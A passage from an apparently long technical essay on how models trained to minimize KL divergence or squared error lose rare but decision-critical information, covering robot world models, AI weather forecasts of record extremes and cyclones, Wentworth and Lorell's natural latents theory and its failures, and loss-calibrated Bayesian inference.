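KL divergence can pick out important choices when the test text contains them. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a 3-bit model with its original on mathematics problems and found the largest divergences at words such as "Wait" and "But", where the reasoning can change course. A developer who measured the divergence at the first token of replies to harmful requests would likewise see all 4.5 nats.

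## What world models trained to predict leave out

Robots and self-driving cars need predictions about their surroundings. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually as a result of actions. Its inputs are often camera images, where a hazard may cover only a few pixels. If limited capacity causes the model to leave out the hazard, a planner that relies on the model can't avoid it.

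### From observations to a plan

A typical system uses its world model in a loop:

1. An encoder compresses the recent observations and actions into a list of numbers z, the state.
2. Given z and a possible action, the model predicts the next state and the reward.
3. It repeats this step for a whole sequence of actions, each time starting from the state it has just predicted.
4. A planner compares the total predicted reward of many sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and starts again with a new observation.

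Other systems train a policy on the model's predictions, and the policy then acts without consulting the model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. If z loses the obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path, the planner may choose it, and the robot may detect the obstacle too late to stop.

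### Squared error and small objects

Many world models learn by minimizing the squared error between the predicted and actual observation. This is a form of log loss. Suppose a model predicts the brightness x of a pixel with a normal (Gaussian) distribution that has mean m and a fixed standard deviation σ. Its log loss is

−ln q(x) = (x − m)² / 2σ² + ln( σ√(2π) )

The second term is constant, so minimizing the average log loss means minimizing the average squared error. The m that minimizes it is the average of x given the information available to the model.

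In an image of 256 by 256 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, a distant pedestrian might cover 16 pixels and differ from the road by 0.5. Leaving the pedestrian out adds 16 × 0.5² = 4 to the squared error. Reducing the typical error in the other 65,520 pixels from 0.05 to 0.04 lowers the squared error by 65,520 × (0.0025 − 0.0016) ≈ 59. A model with room for only one of these improvements will learn the texture of the road. If the pedestrian appears in one frame in a hundred, learning the texture reduces the average error about 1,500 times as much as learning the pedestrian.

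With σ = 0.1, leaving the pedestrian out adds 200 nats to the loss in every frame where they appear, whereas ignoring the link between the plant's warning light and disasters added almost nothing. The model still drops the pedestrian because modeling the background reduces the loss even more.

Uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose a pedestrian behind a parked van has a 1% chance of stepping out. The image with the smallest expected squared error shows them at 1% of their full contrast, so a planner would receive an image of an almost empty road. Including even this faint trace lowers the expected error at each of the pedestrian's pixels by only 1% compared with leaving them out. A model that could give separate probabilities to "steps out" and "stays hidden" would keep both possibilities, but a Gaussian of fixed width can't do this because it has only one peak.

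*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as a compression of how the physical world changes, built with finite computing resources. According to the paper, most variation in video comes from things like viewpoint, lighting, texture and clutter, which rarely matter for a task.

In *Compression Forcing*, Huang, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) try to change what the compression keeps first. Most image compressors for world models are trained to reconstruct pixels and spend the same number of tokens on every frame. Theirs produces an ordered list of tokens. The early tokens are trained mainly to predict the following frames given the first, so they only have to describe what changes. The later tokens are trained to rebuild the whole clip, so they add static detail. Huang and colleagues report better predictions and better evaluation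 of robot policies. But motion is only a rough guide to importance. A cable hanging still across a robot's path would probably be encoded in the late tokens, which are dropped first when the list has to be short.

### Accurate models that plan badly

There is a theoretical case for training on prediction alone. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bound that extends the square-root bound on regret to long sequences of actions. Let rewards lie between −R and R, and let each reward count γ times as much as the one before it. If the model's average KL divergence per step is ε, its error in predicting a policy's total reward is at most

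√2 γR√ε / (1 − γ)²

plus a similar term that grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. So a sufficiently accurate model is safe to plan with. But with γ = 0.99 the total reward can only lie between −100R and 100R, and the bound exceeds that whole range once ε reaches about 0.0002 nats.

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested how strongly likelihood and reward correlate in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, then compared each model's likelihood on held-out data with the reward a planner earned using it.

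Models that assigned higher likelihood to held-out data from expert runs tended to get more reward. The relationship weakened as the held-out data covered more of the possible states, and there was no clear trend when it covered all of them. This is partly expected, because a good controller never visits most of those states, so predicting them badly doesn't reduce its reward. On the cart task, reward peaked at a very different point in training from the one where held-out loss was lowest.

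In a second experiment, Lambert and colleagues tried to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They took a good model of the cart, with a reward of 176, and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. Their search heavily penalized any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The plans made with the two models looked alike except around one moment, when a small prediction error changed the outcome.

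This proves that a bad model for planning can be very close to a good one and score just as well. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, since training doesn't search for one. A planner, however, searches for actions with high predicted reward, so it tends to find actions whose reward the model overestimates.

The experiments are old and used small models. Later work supports the main finding but complicates it. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that try to bring the two objectives together, some by requiring only that the model give the right value estimates (value equivalence). They also cite work in which extra accuracy improved reward less and less. But they note that learning one step at a time is optimal in theory if the agent tracks all its uncertainty about the model, which is rarely practical.

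Some successful systems do not reconstruct observations. MuZero, which plans by searching through possible moves, predicts only rewards, values and a policy. Its state does not have to encode background texture, but what the state keeps depends on the reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something that determines which action is safe.

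### Warnings without measurements

Several papers from 2026 argue that these omissions matter for machines that can hurt people. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car turning left across traffic. The crossing will most likely be clear, but a pedestrian might emerge from behind an obstruction, and that less likely future may determine whether the car should accelerate. In another example, two futures look nearly the same in pixels, but in one a guardrail and a neighbouring vehicle leave the car no room to swerve. For a humanoid robot carrying a load, the details that matter are foot contact, friction and balance.

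Ma and colleagues add that a separate risk score, applied after prediction, cannot reliably repair the loss. Once the state has dropped the obstruction or the escape route, the score cannot account for it. They suggest testing a possible future by removing it and checking whether the ranking of actions changes, which is close to asking whether dropping it causes regret.

The argument is sound, but the cases above are examples and proposals. Ma and colleagues report no experiments, and the robot that loses track of an obstacle is hypothetical. A direct test would train several models with the same computing budget but different objectives, then compare the regret of the plans made with each. Lambert and colleagues held likelihood fixed instead of the budget. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models for robots and vehicles, lists usefulness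 for decisions under a budget among the field's open problems. Weather forecasting has much better evidence of failures measured on a large scale.

### Record-breaking weather

A learned weather model predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input to forecast later times. Its forecasts help people decide on warnings and evacuations, though the model doesn't choose actions. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

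*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better.

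Zhang and colleagues then looked only at places and times where the weather broke the local record for that month, set between 1979 and 2017. There were 162,751 such cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. HRES beat every learned model on these cases at almost every lead time, with the largest gap in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem extrapolating beyond their training data.

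### What averaging explains

All three models output a single forecast from the middle of the possible outcomes. GraphCast learned by minimizing squared error, so it aims at their average. Pangu-Weather and FuXi minimized absolute error, so they aim at the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of the average underestimates events selected for being extreme. A short calculation shows how. Let temperature be normally distributed around its seasonal norm, with a predictable part and an unpredictable part, so that the average and the median are the same. On days when the temperature is x above the norm, the perfect average forecast falls short by

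x × (unpredictable variance / total variance)

on average. If the total standard deviation is 5 °C and the unpredictable part has one of 1.5 °C, the ratio is 0.09. The forecast falls short by 1.35 °C on days 15 °C above the norm and by 1.8 °C on days 20 °C above it. It also predicts about 38% fewer days beyond 15 °C than occur. Both errors resemble what Zhang and colleagues found, and neither involves missing data.

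But this cannot explain the whole gap with HRES. If a single physical run were a random draw from the same forecast distribution, it would predict the right number of extremes overall, but on days selected because they broke a record, it would fall short by the same average amount as the distribution's mean. HRES fell short by less, so something else must contribute, perhaps its starting data or finer resolution.

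The results also depend on the reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against the European Centre's own analysis. For wind records that occurred, HRES was closer with either reference, so the learned models' weakness on wind looks more robust to that choice.

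A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent different possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles with the European Centre's physical ensemble on heat in 2022. The scores below are for forecasts three days ahead, and the share of missed records covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

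| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physical, with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles were trained on the same kind of history as the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, so a lack of past records cannot be the main reason those models looked so weak on heat. The learned ensembles still missed 50 to 52% of heat records entirely when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, while the physical ensemble missed 62 to 63%. Which events count as records also depends on the dataset. ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records in 2022 and the European Centre's analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both.

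Van Velthoven and colleagues set thresholds as much as two local standard deviations above the old record and used scores that count both missed records and false alarms. Two days ahead, four learned ensembles beat the physical one by 55 to 62% on heat. Most of that gain came from cases where no such heat occurred, because the physical ensemble predicted it about eight times too often. In the 28 cases where it did occur, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physical ensemble.

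Twenty-eight cases are very few, and many may belong to the same heatwave. Scoring only the events that happened also favours a system that predicts disaster too often. Still, an average over all cases can improve a great deal while forecasts of the events that occur get worse, even when the score covers only the extreme end of the distribution. For cold, by contrast, WeatherNext 2's gain at the same threshold came from the extremes that occurred. Results for wind were mixed, and one small model, GenCast-mini, did worse than the physical ensemble throughout.

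### What missing data explains

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of missing data by changing the training data and keeping the objective fixed. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. The researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, a weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Others had no Category 3 to 5 cyclones, the stronger part of the scale, in their training data, either worldwide or in one ocean basin.

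*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a weather model that differed in which strong cyclones were in their training data. All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. Removing strong cyclones from only the Atlantic or the Pacific did much less harm, because the model could apply what it had learned in the other basin. This is the clearest measured case of a model missing a rare, dangerous relationship while its average score stays the same. The cause was the training data, though, and a model trained with a different loss function would also have had no strong storms to learn from.

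Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Around the city, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and another learned model, AIFS, each predicted more than 50 mm. Similar storms had dropped that much rain elsewhere, so the researchers trained GraphCast further on data that capped those storms' rain at 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm. It still predicted the winds and pressure well, and its global accuracy across 72 test dates barely changed.

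Gaps in the training data alone do not explain every failure. Sun and colleagues also examined the five heaviest rainstorms of this type from 2020 to 2023, which reached roughly 90 to 100 mm. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a storm of 126 mm. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai separate the causes better, because the storm was equally rare in the training data at each lead time. FuXi predicted 44 mm one day ahead but only about 25 mm five days ahead, and Sun and colleagues attribute most of the difference to smoothing.

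Researchers give several reasons why learned weather models smooth their forecasts. Neural networks tend to learn large patterns before fine ones, and fine patterns are harder to predict further ahead. Squared error also penalizes a misplaced storm twice. If a forecast puts 60 mm of rain in one grid cell and it falls in the next, each cell has an error of 60², for a total of 7,200. A forecast of no rain has an error of 3,600. If those are the only two choices, predicting the storm gives a lower expected error only when the chance of placing it correctly is above one half. Absolute error, which FuXi minimized, gives the same threshold.

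### Winds at the centre of a cyclone

Cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the points on a global grid, so forecasts there have little effect on a global average score. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared learned ensembles with the European Centre's on 178 cyclones. Across the globe, one learned model, GenCast, was about 1% more accurate overall than another, FourCastNet 3, but its advantage was several times larger around cyclones. Even the score around cyclones did not reveal that, for roughly the first six days of a forecast, GenCast underestimated the strongest winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did.

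Forecasts of cyclone tracks have improved considerably. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's position better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 cyclones that Chalumeau and colleagues could compare. But it underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. This is partly because ERA5 understates these winds. Further training on the European Centre's analysis, where they are stronger, did not remove the bias.

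*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026) describes a more targeted change that seems to have worked. Its global model, WeatherNext Cyclones, learns from a dedicated cyclone database as well as ordinary weather data. It forecasts cyclone strength better than specialized regional models do, and its track forecasts are as accurate as those the best global models make more than a day later. Its input grid is coarser than those of other global models, so large-scale weather data contain more information about a storm's peak winds than forecasters had assumed. A model can learn to use that information when its training data record those winds directly.

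## Natural latents and their approximation errors

Two world models can make the same predictions but use different latent variables, which are variables that a model uses to explain observations but that are not observed directly. Wentworth's post *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign roughly the same probabilities to anything they can observe, although their models have different internal structure. If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system, she may want to know whether a concept she cares about exists in his model.

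In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee that different agents' concepts match. They note that concepts seem to match in practice, since babies learn new words from a handful of examples and people can interpret many structures in neural networks.

### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what both agents observe. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

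- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is a natural latent for two distant chunks of a gas at thermal equilibrium. Either chunk is enough to work out the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help predict the details of the other.

Most concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors by KL divergence:

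mediation error = D( P(X₁,X₂,Λ) || P(Λ)P(X₁|Λ)P(X₂|Λ) ) = I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

redundancy error = H(Λ|Xᵢ), for each part i

The mediation error is the same conditional mutual information that Kjærulff used to decide which links to delete.

Their main theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Suppose Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant. Both parts contain everything about Λ′, and Λ accounts for everything they share, so knowing Λ is enough to know Λ′. With approximation errors this becomes

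H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

The proof starts from the fact that, once Λ is known, learning X₁ leaves at most H(Λ′|X₁) of uncertainty about Λ′. So H(Λ′|Λ) is at most I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁). The first term, I(Λ′;X₁|Λ), is at most the information X₂ and Λ′ together provide about X₁ given Λ, which is at most I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂).

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent that Bob might use. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine it.

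In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and computes the median of each batch. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches. The median is nearly redundant because both batches usually have the same median. If every bias is equally likely initially, the uncertainty about the first median given the second batch averages about 0.04 nats. By the theorem, the uncertainty about the median given the bias is at most that much, and its true value is about 0.03 nats.

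Neither variable is a very good natural latent by itself. The median doesn't explain why both batches have, say, about 70% heads. The exact bias does, but one batch isn't enough to determine it. Longer batches don't remove this error, even under the weaker redundancy measure I(Λ;X₂|X₁), which measures only the information X₂ adds about Λ once X₁ is known. Doubling the number of flips halves the variance of the estimated bias, so the second batch adds about ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats regardless of batch length.

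Such errors can be unavoidable, so a theory of shared concepts has to allow for some error. For two normally distributed measurements with a correlation of 0.9, every latent has a mediation error or a weak redundancy error of at least 0.127 nats. At a correlation of 0.99 the minimum is 0.142 nats, and it falls to zero only when the measurements are identical.

### A channel that might copy its input

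The theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows that the theorem can fail badly when their predictions differ.

Suppose a message X₁ of a million random bits enters a communication channel, and a million bits X₂ come out. One theory is that the channel copies its input, and the other is that the output is random and unrelated to the input. Alice gives the copying theory a probability of 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰, and Bob gives it 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion.

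Alice can use the message as her latent. It mediates perfectly, and she can recover it from the output unless the channel has failed to copy, so the redundancy error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits. Bob can use an empty latent, which is perfectly redundant because its value is constant. Its mediation error is the mutual information between input and output in his model, which is also about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits. When the output matches the input, Alice's probability for the pair is 2⁵⁰ times Bob's, so the KL divergence from her distribution to his is about 50 bits. It is about the same in the other direction.

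| | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Largest error of either latent | 0.000000001 |
| KL divergence between the agents | 50 |
| Difference in information between the latents | 1,000,000 |

The difference between the latents can grow much faster than the divergence. With a mixing probability of 2⁻ᵏ and a message of 2^(k/2) bits, the errors are about 2^(−k/2) bits, the divergence is k bits, and the latents differ by 2^(k/2) bits. At k = 100, the latents differ by more than a quadrillion bits.

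For Bob, copying is a rare-context dependency. It creates a million bits of dependence when it applies, but the mediation error multiplies those bits by 2⁻⁵⁰. If Bob compares the output with the input one bit at a time, each match doubles the odds that the channel copies. After 50 matches the two theories are equally likely, and after 60 the copying theory is about 1,000 times as likely as the other. His empty latent then leaves almost a million bits of dependence unexplained. The model of the two gauges likewise had a tiny average error but was badly wrong once an alarm sounded.

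Fifty bits is a large divergence, even if it is small beside a million. Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing at that size, and Alice and Bob disagree about nearly every message. But the example also works with a small divergence. Suppose both ends of the channel show whether it is in use, and both agents expect it to be in use on one occasion in a million. The divergence is then only 0.00005 bits, or 0.000035 nats, and the average regret from using Bob's model instead of Alice's is at most about two millionths of the stakes. Whenever the channel is in use, their latents still differ by a million bits.

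### Whether the concepts should match

Wentworth considered replacing KL divergence because a small KL divergence arguably doesn't mean that two distributions are close. The argument for keeping it was that it has convenient mathematical properties and fits the methods of information theory and thermodynamics, which Wentworth hoped to use later in the theory. Those methods need bounds that apply to the whole distribution.

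A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proposed counting two distributions as close if they lead to similar actions, including interventions that change how the world works. The commenter's reason was that people want good concepts in order to control the world. In the channel example, whether Alice's and Bob's distributions count as close would depend on the decision. If each had to guess the output, both would guess that it equals the input, because Bob considers every other output even less likely. If they had to pay for the chance to guess, Alice would pay almost the full value of the prize and Bob almost nothing.

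The same commenter doubted that the result was a problem. When researchers are choosing between two theories of how the brain works, one short paper with a decisive experiment can change which concepts they use. Fifty bits is decisive evidence, so changing concepts after receiving it may be correct. Someone else compared this to a phase change, which is acceptable as long as such points are rare.

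Another commenter worried about alignment, where people need to know which concept in an AI system's model they are pointing to. One reply was that models trained on slightly different data probably don't differ in the way that Alice and Bob do. This is plausible for common situations, but two data sets can easily differ in whether they contain a rare event, as in the experiments that removed strong cyclones from a weather model's training data.

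A more promising suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each theory and assign each theory a probability. Bob would then have the message as a latent in his copying theory, and Alice could find it there. However, Bob would have to store a detailed theory that he expects almost never to need. A model with limited capacity that minimizes average log loss would probably drop that theory.

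### Resampling the observations

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to construct a latent without guessing what it should be. The method replaces each variable with a new draw from its distribution given all the others, and the new values together form the latent. In the channel example, Alice's new values are almost always copies of the message. Each of Bob's has a small chance of being a copy and is otherwise noise.

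Their latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they carry. But when Alice and Bob are given the same latent value, their expectations about the message differ by only about 100 bits on average. They disagree much more about how often a value will occur than about what it implies about the message.

In July 2024 an addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* generalized this. Let P and Q be the two agents' distributions over n variables. The difference between their ways of drawing the latent satisfies

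Σ E[ D( P(Xᵢ|the others) || Q(Xᵢ|the others) ) ] ≤ n D(P||Q)

where the sum runs over the variables and the average is taken under P. This follows from the chain rule for KL divergence, because the divergence in one variable given the others cannot exceed the divergence in all of them. For the channel, the limit is 2 × 50 = 100 bits. For an image with a million pixels it would be a million times the original divergence, and the post itself calls the bound mediocre. It suggests working with only a few variables at a time.

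### A theorem that failed on rare values

Resampling also played a part in a different problem. A latent is deterministic if it has small errors under the original redundancy condition, H(Λ|Xᵢ), and stochastic if it has small errors only under the weaker one. A stochastic latent can contain any amount of irrelevant noise. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors exists too, and in April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof.

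In August they posted their own, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). It relied on a theorem from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Suppose both of a latent's weak redundancy errors are at most ε, and we replace the latent with a new draw that depends only on X₂. One error is then zero by construction, and the theorem stated that the other is at most 9ε. The proof had three steps:

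1. Replace the latent with an uninformative constant most of the time. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it is enough to prove the theorem for very small errors.
2. For very small errors, approximate KL divergence by 2 Σ (√P − √Q)², which behaves like a squared distance.
3. Get from the new latent's distribution to its simplified version in three moves, each of length at most √ε. The total length is at most 3√ε, and its square is 9ε.

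Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in how the first two steps fit together. The approximation, like the earlier formula for a small shift in risk, requires the ratio of P's probability to Q's to be close to one. If P and Q assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 to some value of the latent, shrinking both a millionfold leaves 0.0000002 and 0.0000001. The difference is now tiny, but the first is still twice the second.

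A variant of the plant example shows what goes wrong. The warning light is on in a fraction f of all hours, half of those hours have a fault, and no other hour does. X₁ is an inspector's report, which is always correct, X₂ is the light, and the latent is whether the hour has a fault. The report determines the latent, while knowing only the light leaves an average uncertainty of f ln 2 about it.

Now draw the latent again using only the light. If the light is on, a coin flip decides whether the new latent is "fault"; otherwise it is "no fault". For someone who has seen the inspector's report, the light now adds information about the new latent. In an hour without a fault, the new latent is "fault" with probability about f/4, but learning that the light was on raises this to 1/2. The logarithm of that large ratio enters the KL divergence, and the error becomes about

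(f/4) × (1 + ln(1/f))

| How often the light is on | New error divided by old error |
|---|---|
| 1 hour in 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 1 hour in a million | 5.3 |
| 1 hour in a trillion | 10.3 |

The ratio has no upper limit. (The theorem assumed that every combination of values is possible, but giving the impossible ones a sufficiently tiny probability barely changes these figures.)

Gillen and Harwood's own counterexample was numerical, with nearly all the probability on a single outcome. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar results in their tests and attributed them to rounding errors. After checking and extending the new calculations, they thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. The flaw did not affect the theorem that any mediator determines any redundant latent, because its proof does not use resampling.

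### Repairs and other error measures

An early repair that Wentworth and Lorell considered was to measure errors only in predictions of the observations, after averaging over the latent. This fits the idea that a latent matters only for what it predicts, but commenters pointed out two problems. First, the redundancy condition changes only how the latent depends on the observations, so its error would always be zero. Second, someone who learns the latent's value could still be misled. Suppose two fair bits always agree when Λ is 0 and always differ when Λ is 1, and both values of Λ are equally likely. Averaged over Λ, the bits are independent, so the mediation error would be zero even though each bit determines the other once Λ is known.

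With help from a language model, they then proved a weaker result about resampling. Let S be the distribution in which the latent is drawn from X₂ alone, and Q the one in which it is drawn from X₁ alone. Let R be the result of imposing Q's restriction on the original distribution P and then S's. They showed that

D(P||R) ≤ D(P||Q) + D(P||S)

The proof splits D(P||R) into D(P||S) + D(S||R). Imposing S's restriction turns P into S and Q into R, and this step cannot increase the divergence between two distributions, so D(S||R) is at most D(P||Q). The result limits how far two rounds of resampling move the distribution from the original, but not the new latent's own redundancy error, which grew without limit in the example with the light.

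In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, Lorell (2025) recovered the theorem by measuring error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so neither probability can be more than twice the one it is compared with, and a rare value can no longer produce a huge logarithm. But it gives rare contexts even less weight than KL does. It is never more than one bit, so if the channel is in use on one occasion in a million, the divergence for Alice and Bob is at most a millionth of a bit.

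Gillen and Harwood preferred to keep KL and look for another proof. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they searched for distributions where the best deterministic latent does much worse than the best stochastic one. The worst ratio they found between the two total errors was about 1.82 for variables with two values and 1.79 for variables with three. They considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, but variables with more values were hard to search reliably.

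Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, using language models to write the proof and Lean, a proof checker, to verify it. The best deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Further work with AI cut the factor to 96 and showed that it cannot be below 1.948. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 nats, the best deterministic latent's error could be up to 0.02 nats with a factor of 2, but up to 0.96 nats with a factor of 96, which is more than the entropy of any yes-or-no variable.

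The new theorem compares latents within a single distribution, so it does not guarantee that Alice's concepts can be translated into Bob's when they disagree about a rare case.

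## Objectives that include the decision

Minimizing KL divergence can discard a link that a decision depends on. An obvious remedy is to include the decision in the objective by choosing, among the models that fit the size limit, the one whose recommended action has the least regret. This rule is simple but can be hard to apply, because calculating the regret requires the original distribution, which may be too complicated to work with, and the utilities, which may still be unknown.

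### A reactor with two possible temperatures

In Bayesian statistics, the posterior is the distribution of an unknown quantity given the data. Statisticians often replace it with a simpler distribution, usually by minimizing KL divergence in one direction or the other. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) shows how this can go wrong in the example of a nuclear reactor whose temperature is uncertain. The operator can keep the reactor running or shut it down. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical temperature, but the approximation has to be a single normal distribution.

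Suppose the large peak is at 300 degrees and has 90% of the probability, the small one is at 400 degrees and has 10%, and each has a standard deviation of 10. The reactor melts down above 380 degrees. The losses are:

| | Below 380 degrees | Above 380 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0 | 100 |
| Shut down | 5 | 5 |

The operator should shut the reactor down if the probability of a temperature above 380 exceeds 5%.

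| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability above 380 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior | 310 | 32 | 9.8% | Shut down |
| Reverse KL solution | 300 | 10 | almost 0 | Keep running |
| Forward KL solution | 310 | 32 | 1.3% | Keep running |
| Wider normal distribution | 310 | 45 | 6.0% | Shut down |

Both KL solutions give a regret of 4.8. The wider distribution gives zero regret, although its forward KL is 0.10 nats above the minimum. Many other normal distributions would also give zero regret, because regret depends only on which of the two actions a distribution leads to.

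Lacoste-Julien and colleagues avoid calculating the regret by maximizing a lower bound on expected utility. They turn the loss L into a positive utility U = M − L, where M is larger than any possible loss. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, write the bound for an approximation Q and an action h as

ln( expected utility of h ) ≥ −D(Q||P) + Σ Q(θ) ln U(θ, h)

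where θ is the unknown quantity and P its posterior. The algorithm improves Q and h in turn:

1. Keep the action fixed. Multiply the posterior probability of each θ by the utility of that action, rescale, and choose the Q with the smallest reverse KL from the result.
2. Keep Q fixed, and choose the action with the highest average log utility.
3. Repeat until the action stops changing.

With the numbers above, this algorithm would keep the reactor running whichever action it started from. If it starts with a shutdown, the utility is the same at every temperature, so step 1 gives the ordinary reverse KL solution, which misses the hot peak. If it starts with running, the utility is close to zero at dangerous temperatures, so multiplying by it almost removes the hot peak before the approximation begins.

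*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) reports a similar result with its own version of the reactor. The loss-calibrated algorithm and two standard methods that ignore the losses all kept the reactor running. Only the paper's new method, which adds the utility to expectation propagation, shut it down. Expectation propagation approximately minimizes forward KL.

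Increasing M adds the same constant to every utility. This doesn't change which decision is best, but Kuśmierczyk and colleagues show that it weakens the effect of the utilities on Q. With M at 101, running the reactor has a utility of 101 at safe temperatures and 1 at dangerous ones. With M at 1,000, the utilities are 1,000 and 900, and the multiplication barely changes the posterior. The utilities affect Q most when the worst possible utility is zero.

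### How much the utilities helped

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested their algorithm on 100 small artificial data sets with two classes. They measured regret on a scale from 0 for the best decisions to 1 for the worst. When the loss for missing a positive case was about five times the loss for a false alarm, their algorithm scored 0.0084, compared with 0.0099 for the same kind of approximation without the losses. Expectation propagation, which also ignored the losses, scored 0.0011, so using a better general approximation helped far more than including the losses. In a similar test, Morais and Pillow found no significant difference between either of their two methods and its loss-calibrated version.

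The gains look larger in a neural network with too little capacity for its task. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, add a utility term to the usual log loss. For an input x with true class y, the objective to minimize is

−ln Q(y|x) − ln Σ u(h, c) Q(c|x)

plus a penalty on large weights. The sum runs over the classes c, and u(h, c) is the utility of giving the label h when the true class is c. During training, h is always the label that currently has the highest expected utility.

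They trained a network on 367 street images to label every pixel, with a utility function that favoured pedestrians, cyclists and cars over trees, buildings and sky. Each score below is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover together.

| Training objective | Road | Tree | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
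| Log loss with utility term | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.13 |

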